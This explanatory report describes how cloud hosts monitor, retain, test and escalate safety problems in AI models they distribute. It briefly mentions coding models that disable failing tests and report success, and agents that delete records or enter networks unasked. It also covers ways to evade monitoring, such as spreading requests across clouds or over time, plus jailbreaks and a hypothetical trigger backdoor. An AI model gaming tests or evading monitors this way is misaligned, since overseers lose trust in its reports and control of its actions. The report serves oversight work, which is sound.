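# How cloud hosts detect and escalate safety problems in the AI models they distribute

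## What does a cloud host do when it distributes another company's AI model?

A cloud host is a large cloud company, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, that sells customers access to AI models that other companies trained. The model developer is the company that trained a model and wrote the rules for its use, such as Anthropic for the Claude models or OpenAI for the GPT models. Customers reach the models through a managed model service, which lets their software call many models by API (application programming interface, an agreed format for requests between programs). The host buys the chips, loads the models, keeps them running and bills customers.

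Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs Bedrock, which AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds Amazon CloudWatch metrics for OpenAI- and Anthropic-compatible APIs* (2026) describes as a "fully managed service". Microsoft has Foundry, and Google has the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which was called Vertex AI until recently, according to ERP Today's *Managed Claude on Google Cloud Shows the Model-Governance War Is Heating Up*. An AWS executive quoted in Haranas's *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models* (2026) said Bedrock offers over a hundred models. Bedrock had more than 300,000 active customers in October 2026, according to AWS figures in Valora Analitik's *AWS amplía su alianza con OpenAI y presenta el modelo Ergo* (2026). OpenAI's models joined it only in June 2026. Amazon also sells its own models on Bedrock, including Ergo, a coding model it launched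 in December 2026, so it competes with the developers whose models it distributes.

A host can come across a safety problem before the developer does. In June 2026, Amazon's report of a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led to a US government order that took the model offline. A host's chance of noticing such a problem depends on which machines it operates and which text it can read.

### The path of one request

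Suppose an insurer's claims software uses Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock to summarise accident reports. The software first combines an instruction and the report into a prompt, the text that goes into the model. At this stage the prompt is on machines that the insurer controls, and only the insurer can read it.

The software then sends the prompt over an encrypted connection to Bedrock. AWS operates every machine from this point until the answer comes back. It checks the caller's credentials, and if the insurer uses Bedrock's newer address, the text stays encrypted until it reaches Mantle, the engine that runs the models. AWS describes Mantle as a "zero operator access" design, meaning that its staff have no technical way to access customer data. According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, the machines have no remote-login tools, and the system accepts only software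 updates that carry a verified signature.

The host runs the text through classifiers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* defined a classifier in June 2026 as an algorithm that processes inputs and outputs and assigns a type of harm and a level of confidence. A request for help with a bomb might score as "violence, high confidence", while the accident report should score low for any harm. Some checks run immediately. For instance, if AWS's system detects apparent child sexual abuse material in an image, Bedrock can block the request and return an error. Other checks run later, on stored traffic. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI*, the insurer can also use Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters for things like hate speech and prompt attacks, and set the thresholds itself.

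The model sits in what AWS calls a model deployment account, an isolated part of its cloud. Each region where Bedrock operates has one such account per developer, and the Bedrock team owns and runs all of them. After Anthropic delivers a model, AWS copies Anthropic's software into the account, which Anthropic then cannot access. According to AWS's *Data protection*, developers therefore see neither Bedrock's logs nor customers' prompts and completions (the model's outputs). The summary of the accident report, which the classifiers may also check, goes back to the insurer without Anthropic seeing it.

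Data retention, the storing of customers' inputs and outputs for a set period, varies by model. AWS stores nothing with Opus 4.8, which the industry calls zero data retention. If the insurer had picked Fable 5, AWS would keep both the report and the summary for up to 30 days, according to AWS's *Data retention*. When someone discovers a new form of misuse, a host can search a month of stored traffic for earlier cases. Without stored traffic, it can only watch for new ones.

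Retention also weakens the promise that no operator can read customers' inputs or outputs. In April 2026, AWS still told customers in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that Bedrock did not store either. The November 2026 text of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* keeps the zero-access language but makes exceptions for particular models, and for Fable 5 it allows AWS staff to review traffic that a classifier has flagged. All of this is AWS's account of its own systems. It is detailed, but customers have to take much of it on trust.

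### Three ways to divide control

Claude on Bedrock is a closed model, meaning that Anthropic does not publish its parameters (the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves), and AWS runs it inside its own accounts. Microsoft likewise runs OpenAI's models in Foundry on its own Azure cloud, apart from any service that OpenAI operates. It filters prompts and outputs and does not make the text available to OpenAI. When its monitoring flags something, authorised Microsoft employees can look up the flagged prompts by request number, from secured workstations and with a manager's approval. Google offers a "Google managed" version of Claude for which Google sets the rate limits, sends the invoice and governs data handling, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. Google Cloud uses its abuse monitoring there to enforce Anthropic's terms.

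This arrangement is odd because the host enforces rules that another company wrote, in traffic that company cannot see. The developer learns about misuse mostly from what the host chooses, or has agreed, to pass on. In June 2026 AWS reserved the right to share classifier metrics with developers, though not the underlying text. For some models in Foundry's catalogue, Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* allows Microsoft to give the developer a customer's contact details and usage volume, but not prompts.

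The division of work between a cloud host and a model's developer can change within months. When Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for storage and human review in order to use it, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported. By November, AWS had taken over the reviewing and was sending Anthropic no content.

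The machine's location, by contrast, has very little effect on who operates it or who can access the content. Since December 2026, customers have been able to run Claude through Bedrock inside their own data centres. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) states that the customer supplies only the space and the power. AWS still installs and operates the equipment, and Anthropic still has no access to the content.

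In a different arrangement, the developer runs the service and the cloud company sells it. AWS (2026) launched Claude Platform on AWS this way in May 2026. Customers log in with an AWS account and pay an AWS bill, and AWS handles identity and billing data. Anthropic operates the system and processes the prompts outside AWS's security boundary, sometimes on another company's cloud. Customers accept Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy when they sign up. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* directs customers to Bedrock if they need AWS to be the only company processing their data.

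Anthropic operates Claude in Microsoft Foundry, even when customers choose the option labelled "Hosted on Azure". Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes both this option and "Hosted on Anthropic" as services that Anthropic operates, the first on Microsoft's infrastructure and the second on its own. Microsoft confirms that Anthropic operates the inference (the running of the model on a customer's prompt) and is the data processor. With the Azure option, text that Anthropic's safety systems flag stays in storage on Azure, where Anthropic can review it, while classifier scores and account identifiers go to Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic therefore monitors Claude in Foundry, although Microsoft monitors the GPT models offered there.

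The remaining arrangement involves open-weight models, whose parameters the developer has published. A host can download and run such a model without any continuing relationship with the developer. AWS offers several on Bedrock, including OpenAI's gpt-oss models and NVIDIA's Nemotron, according to AWS's *Run NVIDIA Nemotron and OpenAI GPT OSS models on Amazon Bedrock*. AWS's abuse rules are lighter for these models. For OpenAI's other models, AWS keeps classifier-flagged traffic for up to 30 days, but it exempts the gpt-oss family. A customer who wants even less supervision can download the model and run it elsewhere, where neither the host nor the developer can see how it is used.

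| Arrangement | Examples | Who operates the model | Who can read the content, apart from the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host runs a closed model in its own accounts | Claude on Bedrock; OpenAI's models in Foundry | Host | Host's reviewers, in limited cases that vary by model; not the developer |
| Developer runs the service, cloud company sells it | Claude Platform on AWS; Claude in Foundry | Developer | Developer, within its retention rules; the host handles login and billing |
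| Host runs an open-weight model alone | gpt-oss on Bedrock | Host | No person, by AWS's account, though automated checks may run |

The same model can fall under more than one of these arrangements. AWS sells Claude Fable 5.1 through both Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026). An attacker who split their work between the two would leave some of the evidence with AWS and the rest with Anthropic, and neither company could piece it together without the other's help.

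### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure that stops or limits harmful use. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and classifiers catch some of the harmful requests that training misses. Access limits keep the riskiest versions from most customers, and monitoring flags accounts with suspicious activity. Fable 5 came with a less common safeguard. When a user sends it a harmful prompt about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to AWS. Anthropic sells the same model without those limits, as Claude Mythos 5, only to a small group of vetted customers.

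A model's trained tendency to refuse is part of its parameters, so anyone who receives the parameters also receives that safeguard. A classifier is a separate system that a company has to install, run and keep up to date. The open-weight arrangement therefore has the weakest safeguards of the three. Unless the host adds its own classifiers, the model's training is the only safeguard, and a customer who has the parameters can weaken or remove the refusals by training the model further.

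A jailbreak, which some sources call a bypass, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a model might refuse to write code that breaks into a certain make of office router, but write it when a user presents the request as repairing a damaged file. This jailbreak is narrow if it works only for router code, and universal if it unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviours, such as giving instructions for making a nerve agent and for forging identity papers.

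The seriousness of a jailbreak depends on both its breadth and its capability gain, or uplift, which is how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. If anyone can find working router code with a search engine, the narrow jailbreak above gives an attacker very little. If the code exploits a previously unknown flaw, the jailbreak gives an attacker a great deal, possibly more than a universal jailbreak that yields only textbook material. Two companies can therefore agree on every fact about a jailbreak and still disagree about whether it is an emergency.

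### Three kinds of safety problem

Sometimes a customer misuses a model that has no fault to repair. For example, a fraud ring might open a Bedrock account and have the model write thousands of letters from a bank that does not exist. Each letter may look harmless to a classifier, because the evidence is in the pattern of the account's traffic. The company that operates the service is therefore best placed to find the misuse and act on it. AWS can email the customer to ask what the account is for, and can suspend access if the customer does not reply or does not comply with the rules.

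A failure of the safeguards is different because it can be found without anyone having done harm. For example, a researcher or one of the host's own testers may find a jailbreak and write it up. Closing the tester's account wouldn't help, because the weakness is in the model or its classifiers and anyone else can exploit it. If it is in the model, every other host that offers the model has it too. A host can add a filter or withdraw the model from its own service, but retraining a closed model is the developer's job, so the finding has to reach the developer. The jailbreak that Amazon reported in June 2026 was a problem of this kind.

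A model can also behave dangerously when the user has asked for nothing wrong. Programmers know the mild form, in which a coding model that cannot make a failing test pass disables the test and reports success. AWS advertises Fable 5.1 as less likely to take such shortcuts. The serious form involves agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating other software, often for hours without supervision. An agent with access to a company's systems might delete records or enter a network without permission. Classifiers built to spot harmful text are poorly suited to catching this, since a command that wipes a database looks much like one that tidies it. AWS has begun to sell a tool that could help, Greenlight, which turns a company's plain-language instructions into rules that software can check separately from the model, as ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026) reports. Greenlight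 is still in preview, and because it checks an agent against the customer's own instructions, its usefulness depends on the customer writing the right ones.

Some incidents will fit more than one heading. A thief who uses a jailbreak to get working attack code has misused the model and also shown that its safeguards fail. On Bedrock, AWS could suspend the thief's account without asking anyone. But if only AWS knew about the jailbreak, Anthropic would have no reason to fix it, and the same prompt might keep working in Foundry and on Google Cloud.

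## How do hosts detect misuse in their customers' traffic?

A host can rarely tell from a single request that a customer is misusing a model. For example, a letter written for a fake bank looks much like one written for a real bank. Hosts therefore score requests for signs of harm, add up the scores for each account, question customers whose totals look suspicious, and suspend those who have no good answer. How well this works depends largely on how many innocent customers the scores flag and how much text the host has kept to check the scores against.

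### From a flag to a suspension

Of the three large hosts, Microsoft describes the process in the most detail. It wrote in July 2025 that, for the OpenAI models it runs, classifiers check prompts and completions for several types of harm and rate the severity of what they find. A separate system then scores the customer's pattern of use. Microsoft says the score rises with the frequency and severity of the harmful content, and with signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts. A translator of crime novels who triggers the violence classifier every few days could therefore still score low, while someone who rewords the same blocked request forty times in an hour should score high.

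When an account looks suspicious enough, Microsoft may sample its prompts and completions for review. By default, another AI model reviews the sample, and Microsoft does not store text for this purpose. Employees review it when that model is unavailable or its confidence is too low, and they can overturn the flag. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend customers without that chance if the abuse is severe or recurring.

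AWS leaves more of the investigation to the customer. Its trust and safety team sends an abuse report with a small sample of prompt IDs, according to AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications*. The customer should reply within 24 hours, look for a wider pattern and for signs that an outsider got into the account, and then report what it found and changed. If it believes nobody broke the rules, it can explain its business and supply example prompts. The customer is often a company with its own users, so the abuser may be someone AWS has never dealt with. AWS advises such companies to deal with the user and also to look for the weakness in their application that allowed the abuse.

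Under this procedure, AWS might ask a customer about prompts that neither of them can read. Bedrock does not log prompts for the customer unless the customer asks for it, and for many models AWS stores no text either.

### Why hosts count flags by account

Harmful requests are so rare that even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a host has 10,000 ordinary accounts that each send 1,000 harmless requests in a month, and five accounts that each send 20 harmful ones. Its classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

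| | Ordinary accounts | Misusing accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of accounts | 10,000 | 5 |
| Requests in total | 10,000,000 harmless | 100 harmful |
| Flags in total | 10,000 | 95 |
| Average flags per account | 1 | 19 |

The host ends the month with 10,095 flags, of which 95 (0.94%) are real. A reviewer who opened flags at random would read about 106 for every real one.

The last row of the table shows that the host does much better if it ignores single flags and looks only at accounts with ten or more. It will almost certainly find all five misusers. An ordinary account gets one false flag on average, and the chance that any of the 10,000 reaches ten is about one in a thousand. If the host lowered the threshold to five flags, about 36 ordinary accounts would cross it too.

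A host can count flags using only each request's score and the account that sent it, without keeping the text. Bedrock worked this way in early June 2026, when AWS said it used classifier metrics to find recurring behaviour and stored no inputs or outputs.

False flags cluster in practice because some customers work with harmful material, but the calculation assumes that they fall at random across customers. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 ordinary accounts belong to security firms, whose staff routinely ask about malicious code, and the classifier wrongly flags 2% of their requests. Each firm collects about 20 flags, slightly more than the average misuser. The classifier's overall error rate could still be 0.1% if the other accounts had slightly fewer flags. About 55 accounts then cross the threshold, and only five of them are misusing the model. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because it would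 exclude the misusers as quickly as the firms.

Like security firms, police analysts who read threats, health workers who process notes from a crisis line and moderators who sort users' complaints can run into refusals, according to AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock*. AWS concedes there that safety mechanisms cannot distinguish malicious intent from a legitimate business need.

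Better classifiers help somewhat. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims that the company's newest cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests than before. If the invented firms' flags fell by the same proportion, the firms would average eight flags each, and about 14 of the 50 would still reach ten. But part of the improvement comes from a rule change. Fable 5.1 lets users search for software vulnerabilities, which the earlier safeguards treated as misuse, so the classifier's ability to tell attackers from defenders may have improved less than the 60% figure suggests.

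Another option is to identify defenders in advance. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for customers who want to use Claude for security work. On Google Cloud, a customer who uses Opus 4.7 or a later Opus model within that programme must accept logging of all its prompts and responses, which Google does not require for other uses of the same model. The customer gets fewer refusals, and Google can use the logs to check that the work is legitimate.

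Human review is the remaining way to tell penetration testers from thieves. A small team can't read 10,095 flags properly, but it can read samples from 55 accounts. A tester's prompts might name a client and a contract, while a thief's might not. Review only works if the host has kept some of the text. Microsoft lets approved customers switch off storage and human review of their prompts, but warns that this may make detection less accurate.

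### How Amazon's rules changed in 2026

On 3 June 2026, AWS told customers that abuse detection on Bedrock was "fully automated", with no human review and no storage of inputs or outputs. By 17 October, the rules depended on the model. AWS said it would keep all traffic to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, and that its staff might review anything a classifier flagged. For OpenAI's models, except the open-weight gpt-oss family, it would keep only flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days. The wording was the same on 4 November. The October and November versions both come from the documentation for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, and AWS notes that its services can vary by region.

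A different arrangement applied between these two versions. When Fable 5 launched on 9 June, customers had to let AWS send their text to Anthropic. Securosis, a security research firm, complained that AWS had given up its neutral position between customers and developers: "The broker is now a passthrough." By 23 October, AWS had labelled the setting that allowed this transfer "legacy" and said it no longer caused any content to leave AWS.

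AWS says that some developers require human review as a condition of access to their models. To use Fable 5, a customer must now switch on a setting called "aws_review", and a customer who has chosen zero retention gets an error message. The setting does not affect models such as Opus 4.8, whose traffic AWS still discards. Most customers who object to the review therefore have to use a different model. Anthropic decides which of them get an exemption, even though AWS stores and reviews the text.

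A host that keeps all traffic can search it later for misuse that its classifiers missed, though keeping only flagged traffic is better for privacy. Suppose AWS's classifiers miss a scam, and AWS learns of it only in the fourth week. With Fable 5, where all traffic is kept, AWS can search the past month for the same wording and find the earlier victims. With an OpenAI model, it can search only the requests that a classifier flagged at the time, so it can't find the ones the classifiers missed.

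The autumn text also omits AWS's earlier right to share classifier metrics with developers. AWS may have stopped sharing the metrics or moved the permission elsewhere in its terms.

The autumn text also predates Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the same 30-day policy to Fable 5.2 on every platform that offers it, including Bedrock. Covered models are those Anthropic considers capable enough to need extra safeguards. Anthropic requires retention for "at least 30 days" by default, whereas AWS promises to keep text for "up to 30 days", so keeping it for exactly 30 days would satisfy both.

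### Microsoft's and Google's rules

Microsoft's rules vary by model developer. For OpenAI's models in Foundry, it stores text for human review only when its systems have flagged the text or linked it to a suspicious pattern. Microsoft's formal privacy documentation doesn't include a retention period, but one of its employees wrote on the company's help forum that Microsoft keeps the text for up to 30 days (Singh, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*).

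Only customers with a Microsoft account team, or in certain programmes, can apply to opt out of this storage. Automated systems may still check prompts as they arrive after a customer opts out. If these systems find severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to turn human review back on. Microsoft warns that opting out may be harder for some advanced models.

Anthropic does the monitoring for Claude in Foundry. Microsoft says customers can have zero data retention there, but Anthropic's 30-day retention rule overrides this for the covered models. A company with zero retention on its Azure subscription must open a separate one to use Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. It is less clear where flagged text goes. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) interpreted Microsoft's documentation as allowing flagged text to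 leave Azure for review by Anthropic's trust and safety team. Anthropic tells Bedrock customers that retained data stays in AWS, but its retention guidance has no equivalent statement for Foundry.

Google sorts models by how dangerous it considers them. For most partner and open-weight models, Google Cloud leaves prompt logging off by default. For partner models that it designates "Advanced AI", it logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days, and authorised employees may read what its classifiers flag. Someone with authority to bind the customer must consent to these terms once per project. The "Advanced AI" category contained only Claude models in August 2026. By late November it also included OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

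Google and Anthropic describe the handling of Fable 5 customers' data differently. Google tells customers that they must enable data sharing with Anthropic, while Anthropic tells them that retained data stays in Google Cloud. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's tools analyse the logs inside Google's systems. In November, Google added that developers, as well as Google, run automated tools on the logged data, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

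| Model and host | Text kept for abuse monitoring | Who may read flagged text |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 on Bedrock | All, for up to 30 days | AWS staff |
| Fable 5 in Foundry | All, for 30 days | Anthropic's reviewers |
| Fable 5 on Google Cloud | All, for up to 30 days | Google staff; customers must also allow sharing with Anthropic |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | AWS describes only automated checks |
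| OpenAI's models in Foundry | Flagged text, for up to 30 days according to Singh | Microsoft staff |
| GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna on Google Cloud | All, for up to 30 days | Google staff |

Anthropic's rule is roughly the same on all three clouds, although which company reads the traffic varies. The rules for OpenAI's models differ from cloud to cloud. A customer misusing one of those models would leave less text on record in Bedrock or Foundry than in Google Cloud, so Google Cloud's stricter rule may push misuse to the other two.

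### When the customer is the victim

Suspicious traffic sometimes comes from a thief using an honest customer's credentials. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* explains that the thief can sell access to the models while the customer pays for the usage. Simply suspending the account stops the thief but also shuts down the customer's software.

Counting flags is a poor way to find this kind of misuse. At the error rate in the example above, a large company that sends 100,000 harmless requests a month collects about 100 false flags, so a threshold of ten is useless for an account of that size. If a thief then sends 20 harmful requests through the account, the total rises to about 119. A host with many large accounts would see some of them rise by that much by chance.

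A change in the account's behaviour is a better clue. For example, an account that has only summarised invoices might suddenly call a different model at night or ask AWS for a higher usage limit. AWS's CloudTrail service records which identity called a model and when, and its GuardDuty service looks for unusual use of AI models. Neither replaces a record of the prompts, which Bedrock saves for the customer only if someone configured this beforehand. Without that record, a victim may learn from its bill that someone used the account but not what they used it for.

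The best-documented case involves a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using customers' Azure OpenAI keys to generate illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Microsoft investigated and found that the keys were stolen. The customers had left their credentials exposed on public websites. The network resold access to people who made sexual images, including nonconsensual images of celebrities.

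Microsoft sued ten unnamed defendants in a Virginia federal court in December 2024, and the court allowed it to seize a website that the network relied on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes an amended complaint from February 2025 that named four of the defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It reported that members of the network began blaming one another after the seizure. This is the plaintiff's account, and the claim that the lawsuit disrupted the network rests mostly on what its members wrote online.

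In this case the illicit content led Microsoft to the stolen keys. If Microsoft had stored and checked nothing, the first sign of the theft might have been a customer disputing a bill. Microsoft sued five months after the discovery, and it needed a court's help to act against people who were not its customers and had never agreed to its terms.

### What no single company can see

The amended complaint also alleges that one of the defendants had a tool for using Google's cloud with what appeared to be stolen Google keys. If Microsoft is right, people in the same network were abusing the services of at least two hosts. Each company's monitoring could show only what happened on its own cloud.

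Even an unsophisticated attacker can benefit from this. Suppose one of the five misusers in the earlier example splits the 20 harmful requests evenly between Bedrock, Foundry and Google Cloud. No host receives more than seven, so none can reach the threshold of ten flags, even with a perfect classifier. Splitting the requests between several accounts on one cloud has the same effect on a simple threshold, but that host has all the evidence and can look for links between the accounts.

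A developer could be better placed than a host to detect misuse if it could compare traffic from every platform that sells its model. Anthropic can do this only partly for Claude. It monitors its own platform and Claude in Foundry, and Google requires customers to share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, but AWS does not give it the content retained on Bedrock. OpenAI sees less, because neither Microsoft nor AWS gives it customers' prompts.

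Unlike a developer, a host can see activity across several developers' models. For example, an extortionist might use a Claude model to write malicious code and an OpenAI model to write the ransom note, both through one Bedrock account. Anthropic and OpenAI would each miss half of the scheme even if they received all the traffic to their own models. AWS could connect the two halves, although it would have the text of the ransom note only if a classifier had flagged it.

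The month-long window creates a similar problem, because an attacker who spreads 20 harmful requests over four months sends only about five in any 30-day period. Keeping flag counts for longer than text would expose the slow attacker with little loss of privacy, but the host would then be judging old flags without the prompts that caused them. Companies can also warn one another about attackers, but only after one of them has noticed something.

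### What retention costs and what it buys

Retention keeps confidential text in storage for a month, during which an employee could misuse it, a court could demand it, or someone could steal it. Google does not encrypt its abuse logs with customer-managed keys, so a customer cannot make them unreadable by withdrawing a key. Anthropic says that none of its staff can read retained conversations by default, and that a small group of approved reviewers can do so only through a system that records every access in a tamper-proof log. That reduces the risk that a curious employee will read them, but a law firm may still be unable to let any outsider read its clients' documents.

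Some organisations have restricted or banned Anthropic's models over concerns about data handling. Microsoft, which sells Claude, reportedly restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 because of the retention rule, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*. In an anonymous Reddit comment quoted by InfoQ, a consultant said that a large Dutch bank does not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry. The bank's objection was broader than retention and concerned where the data goes and who processes it.

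Anthropic argues that storing the text is justified despite the drawbacks because some attacks can't be detected from any single request. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. An espionage campaign may consist of many ordinary-looking tasks spread over several accounts. A system that checks each request and immediately deletes it can count flags, but it can't later check whether 40 unflagged requests together amount to a break-in. The argument is sound, and the example of the security firms supports it, since a host needs some text to tell them from the misusers. But Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks it has caught only because it stored the text, so outsiders can't tell how large the benefit is.

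Limiting full retention to the most capable models is a sensible response to this uncertainty. A missed attack does more damage when the model is better at hacking, while the loss of privacy from storing an insurance claim is the same whichever model summarises it. Anthropic and Google both set roughly this limit.

Anthropic's proposed solution is a programme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers, including several of the largest US banks. Customers would keep the retained text in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems would analyse a rolling window of this text for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, any flags would go directly to the customer,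 whose staff would review them. The controls are meant to work on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry as well as Anthropic's platform.

Google automatically checks the logs of one of its own models, a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on cybersecurity work, and keeps them inside the customer's environment for up to 30 days. Large customers with a negotiated agreement are exempt from human review by default. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a rival design, Private Safety Processing, which is meant to detect abuse across several sessions without letting OpenAI's staff see prompts (Channel Insider, *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, 2026).

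Enterprise Frontier Safeguards should work well against stolen credentials, because the customer is the victim and has a strong reason to investigate. It looks much weaker when the person misusing the model is the customer, or a manager senior enough to dismiss the flag. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that it could still police malicious use under the scheme, but if only the customer reviews the flags, much of the policing falls to the customer. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement whether the system can compare traffic across customers. If it cannot, an attacker who spreads work across several companies' accounts would be as hard to spot as before.

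In late November 2026 Anthropic was still describing the programme as rolling out in phases. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention, on Bedrock until 31 December 2026. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still apply to these customers, and it can withdraw the arrangement if someone abuses it. But Anthropic says that checking each request separately and then discarding it is not sufficient against the most sophisticated misuse. If a thief steals credentials from one of these customers during the transition, there may be no text from which to reconstruct what the thief did, unless the customer has kept its own logs.

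## How do hosts test the models they offer?

Monitoring finds problems only after customers have started using a model. A host can look for them earlier by testing the model before adding it to the catalogue, but hosts don't test everything they sell. In April 2026, Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note* said that Microsoft had evaluated the models it sells directly, including several from DeepSeek and xAI. Microsoft had not evaluated the other models in its Foundry catalogue, including Anthropic's models and open-weight models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Customers who used Claude through Foundry were therefore relying on Anthropic's tests and their own, though they could easily have assumed that Claude had passed Microsoft's tests because it was in Microsoft's catalogue.

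### What each kind of test can find

The cheapest test is a harmful-content benchmark, a fixed set of prompts that a safe model should refuse or answer harmlessly. The host runs every prompt through the model, and a classifier or another model labels the answers. These labels give a failure rate that the host can compare across models. For example, Microsoft has used 320 prompts from the HarmBench benchmark, which covers topics such as cybercrime, harassment, and chemical and biological threats.

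A model that answered all 320 prompts in such a test safely could still have a true failure rate of just under 1% on similar prompts, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a host that handled a million such prompts would see about 9,000 harmful answers. A perfect score would also be weak evidence of how the model handles prompts unlike those in the test, such as a jailbreak invented after the test.

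The labels can be wrong too. Foundry has a testing tool for customers in which one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o writes attacks and another grades the answers. Microsoft compared the automated grades with human grades on 1,000 items for each type of harm. They matched well on sexual content and self-harm but less well on violence and hate, partly because the people and the automated grader followed somewhat different guidelines. But Microsoft warns that the tool may label severe violence "very low". The text samples were all in English and only one turn long, so the results may not hold for other languages or longer conversations.

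Red-teaming, a deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave, can find faults that a fixed list of test prompts misses. A tester whose request for malware fails can rephrase it, split it into steps or invent a cover story. The results depend on the testers' skill and time, and a tester who knows no virology can't judge whether a dangerous-looking answer about a virus would work. Automated red-teaming makes more attempts for less money, but Microsoft says its automated tool doesn't replace manual work.

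Security scans examine a model's files, not its answers. Some file formats can carry code that runs when a computer loads the model. A scan may catch malicious code of this kind, but it can't predict how the model will behave. For example, if someone had trained a model to write insecure software whenever a prompt mentions a particular company, that behavior would be spread through the model's parameters, which a malware scanner couldn't distinguish from any other set of numbers.

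These results apply to one version of a model, so a host has to repeat the tests when the developer changes it. DeepSeek's R1-0528, an update to its R1 model, had better reasoning and fewer invented facts than the original. But Microsoft (2025) told customers in June that researchers had found it no better on safety and jailbreak benchmarks, where it still scored below other models. Repeating the tests is a good way to catch a decline in scores, but it can't reveal problems the tests don't cover.

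### DeepSeek-R1 on Azure and Bedrock

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 as an open-weight model in January 2025. Microsoft added it to its catalogue within days (Foley, 2025, *Microsoft makes DeepSeek R1 model available via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub*). Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* claimed that the model had undergone "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations", but gave no results. The speed suggests that people had little time to probe the model by hand, though it doesn't prove that the review was careless, because automated tests can finish in hours.

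By December 2025, Microsoft was more candid. It warned in its catalogue entry, *DeepSeek-R1-0528*, that Microsoft and outside researchers had found R1 "less aligned than other models". It said the model seemed to have had less safety training and was more likely to produce harmful content. The reasoning that R1 writes out before its final answer could be worse than the answer, so Microsoft suggested that customers consider hiding the reasoning. Microsoft's entries for two later models, *DeepSeek V3.1* and *DeepSeek V3.2*, include nearly the same warning.

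Amazon offered R1 from 30 January 2025, at first through a marketplace and a service for importing models, according to AWS's *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock*. Amazon put more emphasis on filters than on its own tests. The Stack took AWS's launch post to mean that customers had to use Bedrock Guardrails with the model. But when the fully managed version arrived, Amazon described Guardrails as something customers "can set up", and recommended them for preventing hallucinations (invented facts) rather than for blocking dangerous answers. AWS advertises that Guardrails block "up to 88%" of harmful content, so even at best about one harmful item in eight gets through.

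The security company AppSOC tested R1 on Azure with and without Microsoft's filters. It found that the unfiltered model performed about as badly as copies downloaded from DeepSeek. The filters cut the failure rate on jailbreak tests from 37.6% to 5%, but failure rates remained very high in some other critical areas. AppSOC used its own commercial testing product, so it had an interest in finding problems.

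A 5% failure rate is a large improvement, but it wouldn't stop a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 different jailbreaks would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once. The host would then depend on monitoring to detect the 19 or so failed attempts.

### What Microsoft told the Senate

On 8 May 2025, Senator Jacky Rosen asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, how the company dealt with AI from adversarial countries. Smith replied that Microsoft didn't let its employees use DeepSeek's app, partly because the app sent data to China. Microsoft treated DeepSeek's model differently because it could run and modify the model itself. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Smith said Microsoft had been able to "change the code in the model" and remove "the harmful side effects". Dataconomy's *Brad Smith testifies Microsoft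 blocked DeepSeek app for employees* (2025) noted that he gave no details of the changes.

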